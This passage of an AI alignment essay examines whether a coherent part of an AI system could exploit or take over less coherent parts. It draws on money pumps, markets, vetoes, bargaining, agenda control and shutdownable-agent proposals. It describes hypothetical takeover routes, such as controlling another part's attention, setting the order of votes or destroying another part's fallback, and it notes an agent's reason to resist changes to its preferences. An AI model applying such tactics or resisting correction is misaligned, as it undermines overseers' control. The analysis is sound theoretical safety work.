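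Rabinowicz regards separate decisions over time as a fact of life, because plans are complicated and people cannot always bind their later selves. He finds separate decisions at a single moment much more artificial, since someone offered three bets together would have to deliberately avoid adding them up. Such decisions may be less artificial in a system made of parts. If one process handles bets about today and another handles bets about tomorrow, perhaps neither process calculates the total.

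The philosopher Isaac Levi denied that a persistent money pump shows any irrationality. He argued that if an agent cannot control its future choices, it does not have the option, in the first round, of refusing every trade, so it has not passed up anything better. He compared the three lost credits to a tax on cyclic preferences, and said that changing one's preferences to avoid a tax is like deciding that the grapes one cannot reach are sour. Rabinowicz replied by imagining an agent that could decide on the whole series of trades in advance but doesn't. Levi answered that such an agent's fault is ignoring available options, not having cyclic preferences. Rabinowicz thought this too demanding, since nobody considers every option.

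This disagreement matters little for the takeover argument, because the incoherent part loses its credits whether the payment is a mistake or a tax. But it does suggest that a designer could protect the incoherent part from the money pump by letting it commit to a plan, without making its preferences any more coherent.

Cyclic preferences may also make a part miss out on gains without making anyone else richer. In Rabinowicz's reversed money pump, the trader pays the agent a little for each swap to something it likes less, and stops after the first refusal. If the trader pays one credit per swap, the part could exchange X for Y, Y for Z and Z for X, and finish with X and three extra credits. Reasoning backwards, however, it rejects the first swap and forgoes the three credits, none of which go to a coherent part.

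### Whether the loser has reason to mind

Suppose the incoherent part notices that it has paid three credits to get back to where it started. Grace questions whether this gives it a reason to reform. The part is worse off by its own preferences, but it still regards each of the three swaps that led there as an improvement. Grace asks why it should reform because of the overall loss and ignore its approval of each swap.

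She supports the doubt with an example about prices. Someone who is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2, will buy an apple for $2 and sell it for $1, or buy it for $1 and sell it for $2. Through such trades they can reach any amount of money without thinking themselves worse off, so in a sense they value all these amounts equally. If a loaf of bread is worth $2 to them, then it is worth both one apple and two, so their valuation of bread becomes inconsistent too. From this position, they can say that becoming more coherent would be better, but they can also say the same of becoming less coherent.

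Grace doesn't think people are like this. Slightly inconsistent people don't seem to regard everything as equally good, and she has the impression that people become more coherent over time. But she thinks we lack an explanation of why that happens that would also apply to an unfamiliar kind of mind.

Her doubt is a problem for anyone who expects incoherent agents to reform themselves, but it helps the takeover argument, which needs a victim that keeps trading at a loss. A part that sees no reason to mind its losses is easy to exploit. So is a part that doesn't weigh reasons but repeats whatever has just worked. Each swap gives it a task it prefers, so simple learning might make it more eager to buy swaps. It would stop only if it could connect its falling balance to the swaps. Other parts of the system might make that connection for it if they lose something when it becomes poor.

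### Competing exploiters

The coherent part could charge a credit for each swap because it alone controlled the task slots. Laibson's lecture notes *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (2018) describe a consumer who mistakenly believes that eating an apple will save his life and would pay $10 million for one. His mistake costs him nothing, because competing shops sell him an apple at the usual price. If he believes that only apples from one farm will save him, and the farmer knows it, the mistake becomes very expensive.

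Competition should also keep the price of swaps low. Suppose two coherent parts can both change the running task, and neither has any other use for the slots. If one charges a credit, the other can get the trade by charging half a credit, and they will keep undercutting each other until the price is close to what a swap costs them. The incoherent part will still cycle through the same tasks, but if swaps cost nothing to perform, it will keep nearly all its credits.

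Laibson works through a similar case with a consumer who has food for three days. She values each day's food by its logarithm, so additional food matters less the more she has. On any day she gives all later days half the weight of the present one. On day 1 she therefore cares about

ln c₁ + ½ (ln c₂ + ln c₃)

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the amounts she eats on each day. On day 2 she cares about ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃. But on day 1 she wrongly expects that on day 2 she will weigh the two remaining days equally. She starts with 3, 2 and 1 units for the three days.

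| Food for days 1, 2 and 3 | With a single trader | With competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the trade on day 1 | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After the trade on day 2 | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

A single trader first sells her an even split of food across the last two days, which she thinks she will want. On day 2 she finds that she wants more food immediately, and the trader sells her that too. She ends up with less food on every day, and the trader keeps about a third of a unit. When traders compete, she changes her mind in the same two ways but trades at fair prices, and she ends up with exactly the food she started with.

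*Safety in Markets* (Laibson and Yariv 2007) proves that in a competitive market, no consumer makes a series of trades that leaves her with strictly less than she started with (a money pump), however poorly she predicts her own behaviour. The theorem assumes that her preferences are time-separable, which means roughly that the value of today's consumption does not depend on what she consumes on other days. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* gives a different condition that also protects consumers whose tastes change. In an earlier version of *Safety in Markets* (Yariv and Laibson 2004), trading has costs and money pumps are plausible, but only for people who misjudge what they will do later.

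These results cover preferences that change over time, so applying them to a part that prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X is only an analogy. Foresight affects the two kinds of incoherence differently. Laibson's consumer is safe even from a single trader if she correctly predicts her own choices, but the part facing a persistent exploiter still lost after predicting its choices perfectly.

Competition also protects only against losing resources. In another of Laibson's examples, the consumer starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units of food for days 1, 2 and 3. On day 1 she knows that on day 2 she will use the market to shift food from day 3 to day 2, and she cannot prevent this. So she eats more on day 1 and ends with 3, 2 and 1. She still has six units, and no trader has made a profit, but her selves on all three days would each have preferred the original division. A market between the parts of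 an AI system could likewise leave all the parts dissatisfied without making any of them powerful.

Some exploitation survives in a market. In *Money Pumps in the Market*, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2008) consider people who ask one previous buyer of a lottery ticket how it turned out, and buy a ticket if that person did well. A seller can overcharge them, because those who happen to ask a winner will buy even when the ticket is a bad bet. Rubinstein and Spiegler show that such exploitation can take the form of ordinary speculation in a worthless asset. A part of an AI system that copies whatever worked once for another part would have a similar weakness.

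Competing firms may also prefer not to correct their customers' mistakes. Laibson found that four years of ink for a $29.99 printer would cost $2,400. He cites a survey in which only 3% of buyers knew the ink price per page when they bought their printer. His model of a bank shows why a rival firm may not profit from advertising the true cost.

For example, suppose an account costs a bank $100 a year to run. Half the customers don't foresee $90 in extra fees, and the other half avoid the fees with $10 worth of effort. The fees bring in $45 per customer on average, so competition lowers the basic price to $55. Careless customers pay $145, while careful ones give up $65 in money and effort. If a rival charges $100 with no extra fees and warns everyone about the fees at other banks, the customers who learn from the warning will stay where they are, because they can now avoid the fees and give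 up only $65.

The bank in this example makes no profit. The careless customers' money goes to the careful customers, who pay less than their accounts cost. In an AI system with several coherent parts, competition could similarly divide what an incoherent part loses among all the parts that know how to avoid the charges. The incoherent part might still end up with nothing, but no single part would have taken over. One part could collect everything only if it were the sole coherent trader or if the coherent parts agreed not to undercut one another.

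## Vetoes, contracts and bargaining between parts

The incoherent part in the money pump loses its credits because it agrees to every swap. But the parts of a system may have rules for making joint decisions, and some of these rules can prevent a loss. The simplest one gives every part a veto.

### A committee in which every member has a veto

In *Why Subagents?*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth represents someone who won't trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse, as a committee of two members who each have a veto. We can give every pizza two scores, one for each member. Cheese gets (0, 0), pepperoni (1, 0), mushroom (0, 1) and both toppings (1, 1). The committee accepts a trade only if neither score falls. It will trade pepperoni for both toppings, but not pepperoni for mushroom, because the first member's score would fall from 1 to 0.

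No trader can money-pump this committee. A money pump leaves its victim with what they had at the start, minus a payment, which is worse for whoever pays. The committee accepts a trade only if it leaves every member at least as well off as before, so no series of accepted trades can end that way. The member who would end up worse off would veto a trade along the way. Members can do this without foresight, just by comparing the pizza they have with the one on offer.

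A veto protects a part only if that part's own preferences are consistent. A part that prefers task X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X could be led around the cycle without ever using its veto, because each swap brings a task it likes better. A veto still protects parts with gaps in their preferences and parts with rules about acts.

Wentworth's main example of such a committee is a market. Two markets with the same prices may hold different goods, because different traders ended up with the wealth. A market has no preference between two distributions of wealth, since some trader would lose from any move between them and would refuse it. As *Why Subagents?* notes, the members never spontaneously redistribute their wealth. Two parts with 100 credits each and consistent preferences would never agree to move directly to 70 and 130. The money pump reached that distribution only because the loser approved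 every step.

A veto also has to be effective. In the comments, one reader doubted that decisions in a mind require unanimity, since a majority of parts might determine what gets attention. Another replied that some parts are strong enough to block a particular decision, and that if we ignore the weaker parts, the mind looks like a committee with vetoes. If so, a part that becomes weak loses its veto. Vetoes could preserve a balance between parts, but not restore it once something else had upset it.

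### A contract that unblocks two trades

Vetoes can block improvements as well as losses. Four years later, Wentworth and David Lorell argued in *Why Not Subagents?* that this gives parts a reason to bargain away some of their vetoes. In their example, two people, John and David, must choose one pizza together.

| Utility for | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
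| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

From time to time, someone offers them a randomly chosen pizza in exchange for the one they have, and they accept only if both prefer it. If they have mushroom and the offer is anchovy, John vetoes the swap. If they have anchovy and the offer is pepperoni, David vetoes it. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, and the two blocked swaps together would have taken them from mushroom to pepperoni.

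So they sign a contract before any offers arrive. John gives up his veto on swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David gives up his on swapping anchovy for pepperoni. Together they then rank sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. Their ranking no longer has gaps, and a single utility function fits their choices.

Whether both gain depends on how often each swap comes up. Suppose that over the next hundred evenings, they are offered a swap from mushroom to anchovy 20 times and from anchovy to pepperoni 80 times. David would gain 2 points on each of 20 evenings from John's concession, but lose 1 point on each of the other 80 from his own. He would lose 40 points overall, so he won't sign.

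Wentworth and Lorell solve this problem by randomising. John gives up his veto for certain, while David has a one-in-four chance of giving up his, decided by a random draw at the signing. On average, 20 evenings then change from mushroom to anchovy, and 20 others change from anchovy to pepperoni. The expected result is 20 fewer evenings of mushroom, 20 more of pepperoni and the same number of anchovy. John and David each expect to gain 20 points.

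The same method works for any three options with this pattern of gaps, provided both swaps can come up. The expected amount of anchovy rises smoothly with John's probability of conceding and falls smoothly with David's, so some pair of probabilities leaves it unchanged. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that such gaps are unstable, because the members have a reason to keep signing contracts until the committee behaves like a single utility maximiser.

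This contract makes the committee coherent without exploitation. The final ranking is a compromise that both John and David expect to benefit from. It differs from John's own ranking, since he prefers mushroom to anchovy, and from David's, since he prefers anchovy to pepperoni. If an AI system's behaviour becomes more consistent over time, contracts like this one could be the cause, even if no part has gained control.

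*Why Not Subagents?* points out that someone who arranged the contract could charge a share of the gains, so a third part could still make a profit. But John and David would pay no more than the contract is worth to them, so the broker's income depends on how much the contract helps them.

The contract benefits both only on average, though. Three times out of four, the draw lets David keep his veto. John has then given up 20 evenings of mushroom for nothing and loses 20 points, while David gains 40. In the remaining case, David loses 40 points and John gains 140. Either way, the loser will wish he had not signed and would take his veto back if he could, so the contract works only if something holds him to it.

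Wentworth and Lorell list several weaknesses in their own argument. John and David ignore the future when they swap pizzas, yet plan for it when they sign the contract. This combination makes sense if a designer, evolution or a training process sets their preferences in advance. If they always planned ahead, they might accept mushroom, hoping to exchange it for a vegetarian's sausage pizza. Mushroom would then lose value as the time for trading ran out, and the contract would need to specify a policy for changing circumstances instead of a fixed ranking.

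The argument also assumes that John and David expect the same offers. Suppose David still expects 20 chances to swap mushroom for anchovy and 80 to swap anchovy for pepperoni, while John expects the opposite. John will sign only if David is more than twice as likely to concede as he is, and David will sign only if he is less than half as likely to concede as John, so no contract of this kind satisfies both. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might still make a deal possible, since people with different beliefs can gain by betting with each other.

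Even when the members share beliefs, many different contracts might be better than none, and the members must agree on one. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that this bargaining can break down. They also note that most economists don't think real markets behave like a single utility maximiser. They comment, half in jest, that either their model holds or there is money to be made by arranging the missing contracts. Another possibility is that many contracts aren't worth the effort of designing and enforcing them, which could also be true inside an AI system.

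### Whether gaps have to close

Thornley (2025) has a practical reason to hope that gaps in an agent's preferences can last. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, he proposes training AI agents to have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long before someone shuts the agent down. He proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent ignores the probabilities of being shut down earlier or later when it decides what to do. This safeguard would disappear if the agent filled those gaps.

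In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley argues that John and David miss out only because they consider one swap at a time. He proposes the Caprice Rule, under which an agent never makes a series of trades if another available series leads to something at least as good by every one of its utility functions and better by at least one. The agent may choose arbitrarily among the remaining series. This extends a policy he had proposed under the name EJT, of never settling for something worse than an option already turned down. If John and David know that an offer of pepperoni will follow the offer of anchovy, the rule forbids them to keep the mushroom, because both of them like pepperoni better. They must accept the anchovy, and may then keep it or trade it for pepperoni. They need no contract, and they still have no preference between mushroom and anchovy.

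If they don't know the pepperoni is coming, they may keep the mushroom and miss out. But they won't know they have missed anything, so the loss gives them no reason to change their preferences. Thornley concludes that only someone who can foresee more than the agent, such as its designer, would have a reason to fill the gaps in advance.

Even a designer might not gain by giving the agent a fixed preference. In a case adapted from Thornley, an agent that never thinks ahead must pick either the Fabergé egg or the wedding album. Half the time, picking the album would later let it swap the album for the egg plus a dollar. The other half, picking the egg would later let it swap the egg for the album plus a dollar. If the agent picks the egg with probability *p*, it misses the extra dollar with probability ½*p* + ½(1 − *p*), which is always one half. The designer therefore has no reason to make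 the agent always prefer the egg, or always the album, unless they believe that one kind of opportunity is more common.

Wentworth objected that an agent that thinks ahead may still not know which trades it will be offered. Thornley answered that the agent can treat the uncertain future as a gamble. If there is an even chance that an offer of pepperoni will follow, accepting the anchovy means accepting a gamble between pepperoni and anchovy. The agent may prefer the gamble to mushroom, prefer mushroom to the gamble, or have no preference. The rule doesn't make it choose something it likes less in any of these cases.

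Another commenter found this too lenient. If the pepperoni offer comes, accepting the anchovy will turn out better than keeping the mushroom. If it doesn't come, the agent has no preference between the results. Accepting is therefore sometimes better and never worse, and surely the agent should accept. Thornley replied that this principle would lead to a cycle. Applied to the egg and the album, it requires the agent to prefer:

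- the album to a coin toss between the album minus a dollar and the egg plus a dollar;
- that coin toss to the egg;
- the egg to a coin toss between the egg minus a dollar and the album plus a dollar;
- that coin toss to the album.

An agent that adopted the principle to avoid missing gains would acquire the kind of incoherence that is easiest to exploit.

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) formalizes Thornley's reply. Under Petersen's rule, the agent rejects any plan it now finds acceptable if, at an earlier point, that plan was worse than another it now finds acceptable. Petersen proves that an agent with gaps in its preferences that follows a rule like this never accepts a foreseeable sure loss or passes up a foreseeable sure gain, even when it doesn't know what will happen. The agent also never has to act against its preferences.

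Such an agent might still end up behaving as if it had no gaps, because each choice restricts later ones. Petersen imagines a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking toward the hay, we can predict where it will end up. Petersen thinks this is harmless, because the mule was free to choose either plan at the start. A real restriction can arise if the agent discovers options it had never considered, but Petersen shows that this restriction is limited. Suppose the options fall into three groups, and the agent can compare options only within a group. Then its choice always remains arbitrary among at least three options, the best in each group.

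Wentworth was not persuaded. In his view, Petersen's agent gives up the gaps in its preferences all at once when it picks a plan, and from then on it acts as though its preferences were complete. Someone who wants to be able to switch the agent off cares about what it does, so it helps them little that the agent could have picked a different plan.

Petersen's proofs show that an agent can avoid waste without adopting one utility function for everything, so the threat of loss does not force it to close the gaps in its preferences. But Wentworth's objection still matters when the agent picks a plan. If the choice is arbitrary, a part that can influence it slightly might get its way every time. A part that wanted the mule to drink would only have to turn its head toward the bucket. No other part would have a reason to object, because none would lose anything it preferred.

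Thornley admits to a related weakness. An agent that prefers tea to coffee has a reason to resist a change that would make it prefer coffee, because it would then choose what it now likes less. An agent with a gap between them has no such reason, because whichever drink it came to prefer, it would never choose something it now likes less. He was still looking for a way around this. For the takeover argument, this means that a coherent part could fill another part's gaps easily, even though it would find them hard to exploit. It could settle every question on which the other part has no preference, and gain a good deal of influence without winning any trades.

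### Dividing 100 units of compute

A contract that benefits both sides leaves open how they divide the benefit. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed an answer. Let u₁ and u₂ be the utilities that two parties get from a deal, and d₁ and d₂ the utilities they get if they fail to agree. The pair d₁ and d₂ is the disagreement point, and each number in it is one party's fallback. Among the deals that leave neither party below its fallback, Nash's solution is the one that maximises

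(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)

Nash showed that this is the only solution that meets four conditions: no other available deal is better for both parties; parties in identical positions get the same utility; the units in which each party measures its utility don't affect the result; and removing a deal the parties would not have chosen doesn't change the result.

Suppose the experiment part and the presentation part of the research assistant must divide 100 units of compute, and each values every unit equally. If neither gets anything without an agreement, the experiment part's share *x* should maximise *x*(100 − *x*). An even split gives 50 × 50 = 2,500, while a split of 60 to 40 gives 2,400. If the experiment part can secure 40 units alone, *x* should maximise (*x* − 40)(100 − *x*). The best split is then 70 to 30, which gives 30 × 30 = 900. In both cases, each part gets what it could secure alone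 plus half of the rest.

| Experiment part's fallback | Presentation part's fallback | Nash's division |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 to 50 |
| 40 | 0 | 70 to 30 |
| 40 | 20 | 60 to 40 |

The division would be the same if the presentation part counted each unit of compute as ten points, because the product would be ten times as large for every split. This matters because the utilities of two parts have no common unit. A rule that maximised the sum of the points would give all 100 units to the presentation part if it used bigger numbers.

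When the experiment part's fallback rises from 0 to 40, the presentation part loses 20 units, even though it makes no mistake and its preferences are perfectly consistent. The experiment part gets its larger share because its fallback is better, not because it is more coherent. It might have its own processor, for example, and an incoherent part with the same processor would be in an equally strong position.

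However, coherence could help a part plan ahead to improve its position. In the last row of the table, the presentation part can secure 20 units alone. If the experiment part can destroy that fallback before the bargaining starts, its own share rises from 60 units to 70, and the presentation part's share falls from 40 to 30. Nash's solution never gives a part less than its fallback, so the presentation part can end up with fewer than 20 units only if it first loses some of that fallback.

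### Parts without a utility function

Nash's formula multiplies together numbers for how much each part gains from a deal. The presentation part's preferences among tables, charts and prose form a cycle, so it has no such numbers for them, and the product is undefined for any deal about these formats.

A gap causes a milder problem. Suppose the presentation part can fall back on 20 units of memory, and values a unit of memory at between one and two units of compute, but no more precisely than that. Its fallback is then worth between 20 and 40 units of compute. If the experiment part has no fallback, Nash's solution gives the presentation part between 60 and 70 units, and something else has to settle who gets the 10 units in between.

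If the presentation part's exchange rate instead changes with context, the formula still gives a definite answer, but that answer depends on when the parts negotiate. The presentation part might value memory at one unit of compute while the system is writing code, and at two while it is talking to a user. An experiment part that could choose when to negotiate would choose a time when the system is coding, and save itself 10 units. A part with a rule about acts, like the doctor's rule against lying, excludes some deals, and the other parts can bargain over the rest.

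Some ways of sharing control don't need utilities at all:

- *Fixed budgets* give each part a certain amount of compute every day, which it cannot transfer. A part with cyclic preferences may waste its own budget, but no other part can collect it. The disadvantage is that a part with nothing to do cannot lend its compute to one that is busy.
- *Turns* let each part decide alone on some of the tasks. A confused part can then harm the others only during its own turns. Projects that need several turns in a row suffer, as when two drivers with different destinations keep swapping seats.
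- *Vetoes* leave things as they are unless everyone agrees. They become expensive as the number of parts grows. If ten parts each block a fifth of all proposals independently of one another, only about 11% of proposals pass.

A designer can also combine them, for example by giving each part a fixed budget and a veto over the few matters it cares about most. The takeover argument is usually about a system with none of these rules, where the parts can trade everything they have at any time. That design is possible, but having several parts doesn't make it the natural one.

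### When it pays to be unable to concede

In the discussion so far, the less coherent part has needed protection, but Thomas Schelling's 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict* suggests that it may sometimes have the advantage. The book is about bargaining between people and between states, and it argues that a party that cannot concede may do better than one that can.

He imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants the seller to believe he won't pay more than $16,000. Saying so is not very convincing, so the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. If the seller knows about the bet and would rather take $16,000 than keep the house, the buyer gets it for $16,000.

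A rigid part of an AI system may be in the buyer's position without having planned it. Suppose the presentation part follows a crude rule never to accept less than 55 of the 100 units of compute, and the experiment part can secure 40 alone. Nash's solution would give the experiment part 70, but the rule leaves it a choice between 45 units with a deal and 40 without one. Since it always picks whatever gives it more compute, it takes the 45, which is 25 fewer than it would get under Nash's solution.

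This advantage depends on the experiment part knowing about the rule. Otherwise it will hold out for more, and both parts will end up with their fallbacks. The same happens if both are rigid and their demands add up to more than 100. A coherent part might also bind itself first, because it can see the benefit. The content of the rule matters too, since a part that must accept every offer does much worse than one that must refuse low offers.

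Even so, Schelling's point undermines a common assumption behind the takeover argument, that the part that calculates better must win. Threats, persuasion and cunning don't work on a stubborn habit. The experiment part might do best to remove the habit, but that would depend on access to the machinery that produces the other part's motives, not on bargaining.

### Protecting the smaller part

Some people want the idea of rationality itself to include protection for the weaker parts. *Geometric Rationality* (Garrabrant, 2022) collects methods that multiply quantities where standard decision theory adds them. These include Nash bargaining and Kelly betting, a way of sizing bets so that one's money grows as fast as possible in the long run.

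In *Respecting Your Local Preferences*, Garrabrant considers an agent in which two thirds wants to save the world and one third wants to play a video game. The world-saving part first reasons that it is the larger part, so the agent should spend all its time saving the world. This proposal doesn't last, and the parts end up Nash bargaining.

Suppose the agent has nine free hours, and each part gets one point for every hour it controls. Let *x* be the number of hours the world-saving part controls. If the agent maximises the weighted sum of the points, ⅔*x* + ⅓(9 − *x*), the world-saving part gets all nine hours. If it maximises the weighted product, *x* to the power ⅔ times (9 − *x*) to the power ⅓, the world-saving part gets six hours and the other part gets three. Giving either part no hours would make the product zero, so the agent always gives both parts some time.

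The parts can still trade. Suppose they have Monday and Tuesday to divide. Monday is worth three points to the world-saving part and Tuesday is worth one, while each day is worth one point to the game-playing part. If the world-saving part gets two-thirds of each day and the game-playing part gets the rest, they get about 2.67 and 0.67 points. If the world-saving part takes Monday and the game-playing part takes Tuesday, they get 3 points and 1 point. Both are better off, and this division also has the highest weighted product.

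An ordinary utility function could produce the same result. If it counted each point for the game-playing part twice, it would assign Monday to saving the world, by 3 to 2, and Tuesday to the game, by 2 to 1. But if Tuesdays became as important as Mondays, the same function would assign both days to saving the world, while the weighted product would still reserve a third of the time for the game. A fixed utility function, even one that started as a fair compromise, can therefore let one part take over when circumstances change, without any part exploiting another. A contract like John and David's has the same weakness, unless the members can renegotiate it.

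Garrabrant's approach gives up the independence axiom, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four, and *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational* openly accepts this. Suppose two parts have equal weight and the system can run only one of two tasks, each worth one point to a different part and nothing to the other. Running either task for certain gives a product of 1 × 0 = 0. A coin toss between them gives each part half a point on average, so the product is ½ × ½ = ¼. The agent therefore prefers the coin toss to either of its possible results. An agent that satisfies all four axioms never does this, because it cannot value a gamble more than the gamble's best possible result.

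A trader could exploit this preference by selling the agent one toss after another. Once the coin has landed, one part has nothing and the product is zero again, so the agent would pay a small amount for another toss. The agent can avoid this by treating the first toss as final, just as John and David must treat the draw in their contract. Garrabrant's agent can protect its parts without being exploited, but only if it keeps to agreements that one part has come to regret.

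*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses a similar product to describe a neural network. In this model, subagents each assign probabilities to what the network might do next, and the network combines these probabilities by a weighted geometric mean. Suppose one of two equally weighted subagents gives a lie a probability of 90%, and the other gives it 0.1%. A simple average would be about 45%. The geometric mean is about 9%, after rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. A subagent that strongly opposes something therefore has a soft veto. The strength of the veto depends on the subagent's weight, so a takeover in such a network would be a change in the subagents' weights. The model assumes that the subagents exist and does not show that a given network contains them.

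### What exploitation needs from the bargain

A coherent part can exploit others by bargaining only if the system lacks most of these protections. Four conditions matter, and how much each one matters depends on the kind of part being exploited.

- *Enforceable deals.* In a simple money pump, the task and the credit change hands together, so nobody has to keep a promise. Any deal in which one side pays now and the other later needs enforcement. The exploiter would benefit most if the others had to keep their promises and it did not. If every part can bind itself, a part with cyclic preferences can bind itself to refuse the whole series of swaps.
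- *Transferable stakes.* The victim must own something that it can hand over, and the exploiter must be able to use it. Compute qualifies if parts can pass it on. A fixed voting weight does not.
- *Unequal fallbacks.* A money pump works even between parts that start with equal resources. Against a part with consistent preferences, however, the exploiter needs a better fallback to get more than an even share in Nash bargaining, and it has to keep that advantage.
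- *No right to refuse.* A part with gaps or firm rules can stop most bad deals by declining them, so the exploiter must be able to impose terms on it. A part with cyclic preferences may keep its right to refuse, since it will not use it.

A designer who could remove only one of these conditions should probably make the stakes non-transferable, because this protects even a part that agrees to everything. The parts would then be unable to make some useful trades, such as exchanging a Monday for a Tuesday.

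## Control of attention and of the order of choices

Making compute and votes non-transferable would stop the parts of a system from trading them, but the parts would still have to decide what the system does. A part that controls which options they consider, and in what order, can often get what it wants even if it owns no more than the others and never offers them a bad trade.

### Three parts and a chair

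Suppose an assistant has three parts with one vote each, and they must choose among plans A, B and C. From best to worst, part 1 ranks the plans A, B, C, part 2 ranks them B, C, A, and part 3 ranks them C, A, B. As on Bales's board of directors, each part's preferences are consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Parts 1 and 3 prefer A to B, parts 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and parts 2 and 3 prefer C to A.

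The parts vote on two plans at a time and keep the winner. One part, the chair, sets the order of the votes but has no other special power. Among plans A, B and C, whichever comes up last wins. A chair that wants A therefore starts with B against C; B wins, then loses to A. A chair that wants B starts with C against A; C wins, then loses to B.

If part 1 is always the chair, it gets its favourite plan every time, and part 2 gets its least favourite. If the order were random, each plan would win a third of the time. Even when part 1 is always the chair, each part still has one vote, and a ledger like the one for the money pump would show no change.

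With so few plans, cycles are rare. If each part ranks three plans at random, the majorities form a cycle in only 12 of the 216 possible cases, or about 6%. In the other cases, one plan beats both others and wins in any order, so the chair can change the result only by leaving that plan out. For example, if parts 1 and 2 both like A best and the chair wants B, the chair can get B only by leaving A out.

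### From any option to any other

Cycles are much harder to avoid when options can vary by degrees in more than one respect, such as how long to spend on an experiment and how much detail to report. *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976) considers voters who each have an ideal point in a space of such options and prefer options closer to it. Unless some option is unbeaten, which almost never happens, a chain of majority votes leads from any option to any other. A chair can therefore nearly always reach the result it wants. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extends the result to much more general preferences.

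The chain can be very short. Suppose three parts vote on how to divide 90 units of compute, which they cannot trade, and each wants as many units as possible. Part 3 is the chair.

| | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 30 | 30 | |
| After the first vote | 0 | 45 | 45 | Parts 2 and 3 |
| After the second vote | 1 | 0 | 89 | Parts 1 and 3 |

A chain of votes can also leave everyone worse off. Suppose a proposal can leave some compute unused. After the first vote, the chair could propose 1, 0 and 46 units, and then 2, 1 and 0. Two of the three parts would vote for each proposal, and all three would end up with far less than the 30 units each they started with. McKelvey showed in 1979 that a chair can generally reach results that every voter likes less than some available alternative.

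The theorem describes a chair in ideal conditions. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, list what these are:

- The chair knows how every voter compares the options.
- Voters will support a proposal even if they like it only slightly better than the current one.
- The chair reveals its proposals one at a time. If it has to announce them all in advance, the voters still don't look ahead or make deals with one another.
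- The existing policy enters the voting at the start, not at the end.
- The chair can make as many proposals as it likes, however much they differ.

The parts of one AI system might meet some of these conditions better than a parliament does. A chair that could observe how the other parts work would not have to guess their votes, and simple parts may never look ahead. The forum post *Agenda Manipulation* suggests that such results may apply better to machines' preferences than to people's.

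### Voters who look ahead

Part 2 could have kept its compute by rejecting the offer of 45 units, if it had foreseen the chair's final proposal. The even split would then have survived the first vote. It would also have beaten the final proposal, because that proposal gives part 1 only 1 unit and part 2 none, so both would vote against it. Every part would have kept 30 units.

However, a chair that expects the others to look ahead can change the order. It announces that the even split will first face the division that gives the chair 89 units, and the winner will then face the division into 0, 45 and 45. Everyone can see that the even split would lose the second vote, so Part 1 expects nothing if the even split wins the first vote and one unit if it loses. Part 1 therefore votes against the even split, and the chair gets its 89 units after all.

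Foresight does limit the chair in other ways. Feld and colleagues cite a theorem by Shepsle and Weingast that if the chair must announce the agenda and the voters look ahead, the chair cannot reach any result that the existing policy *covers*. Roughly, one option covers another if it beats that option and everything that option beats. The even split covers every division that leaves all three parts worse off, so the chair can no longer lead them to 2, 1 and 0 units. But it doesn't cover the division that gives the chair 89 units, because that division beats 0, 45 and 45, which beats the even split.

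Putting the existing policy last in the order of votes protects the parts better, because any change must then beat it in the final vote. British and American parliamentary procedure normally does this. Under this rule, the chair's best proposal gives 31 units to one other part, none to the remaining part and 59 to the chair. The chair still gains a lot, but much less than before.

Feld and colleagues also show that a chair can move a vote toward the centre of the voters' ideal points much more easily than away from it. An extreme result may require an impractically long series of proposals, or proposals that swing wildly back and forth. The chair's room to steer the result depends on the size of the *yolk*, the smallest circle that meets every line with no more than half the voters on either side. For three voters, this is the largest circle that fits inside the triangle formed by their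 ideal points. A chair therefore has plenty of room to steer three parts with very different aims, but may have very little with many parts spread evenly around a centre. Requiring each proposal to be close to the current policy would limit the chair further.

### Two questions for one part

The parts in these examples lost although their preferences were consistent. The same trick works on a single part with cyclic preferences. The part in the money pump, for example, prefers task X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Suppose a coherent part controls which tasks that part compares. If the coherent part wants X to run, it first offers a choice between Y and Z, and then between the winner, Y, and X. If it wants Y to run, it starts with Z against X.

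The coherent part earns no credits this way, unlike with the money pump, but it gets the task it prefers after two questions. It could do this even if the incoherent part had no credits left. As before, seeing all three tasks at once would protect the incoherent part if its cycle is benign in Rabinowicz's sense.

Gaps, which were hard to exploit by trade, are also easy to exploit through the order of choices. Wentworth's pizza committee starts with cheese and will accept either pepperoni or mushroom, but won't then swap one for the other. Anyone who wants it to end up with mushroom only has to offer mushroom first. The members' vetoes don't prevent this, because either pizza is an improvement on cheese.

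A rule about acts is more robust to the order of choices. The doctor refuses to lie whether lying is the first option or the last. But she can only refuse to say something false if she notices that it is false, so a part that controlled her attention might get her to say it by keeping her from checking.

### A planner that starts as a servant

Thane Ruthenis's *Value Formation* (2022) describes how training might produce a part of an AI system that controls what the system thinks about. The account is entirely theoretical. It begins with an AI that training improves in small steps, each of which must help immediately.

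1. Training first produces *heuristics*, simple habits that respond to something in the world by recommending an action. Together they perform much better than chance.
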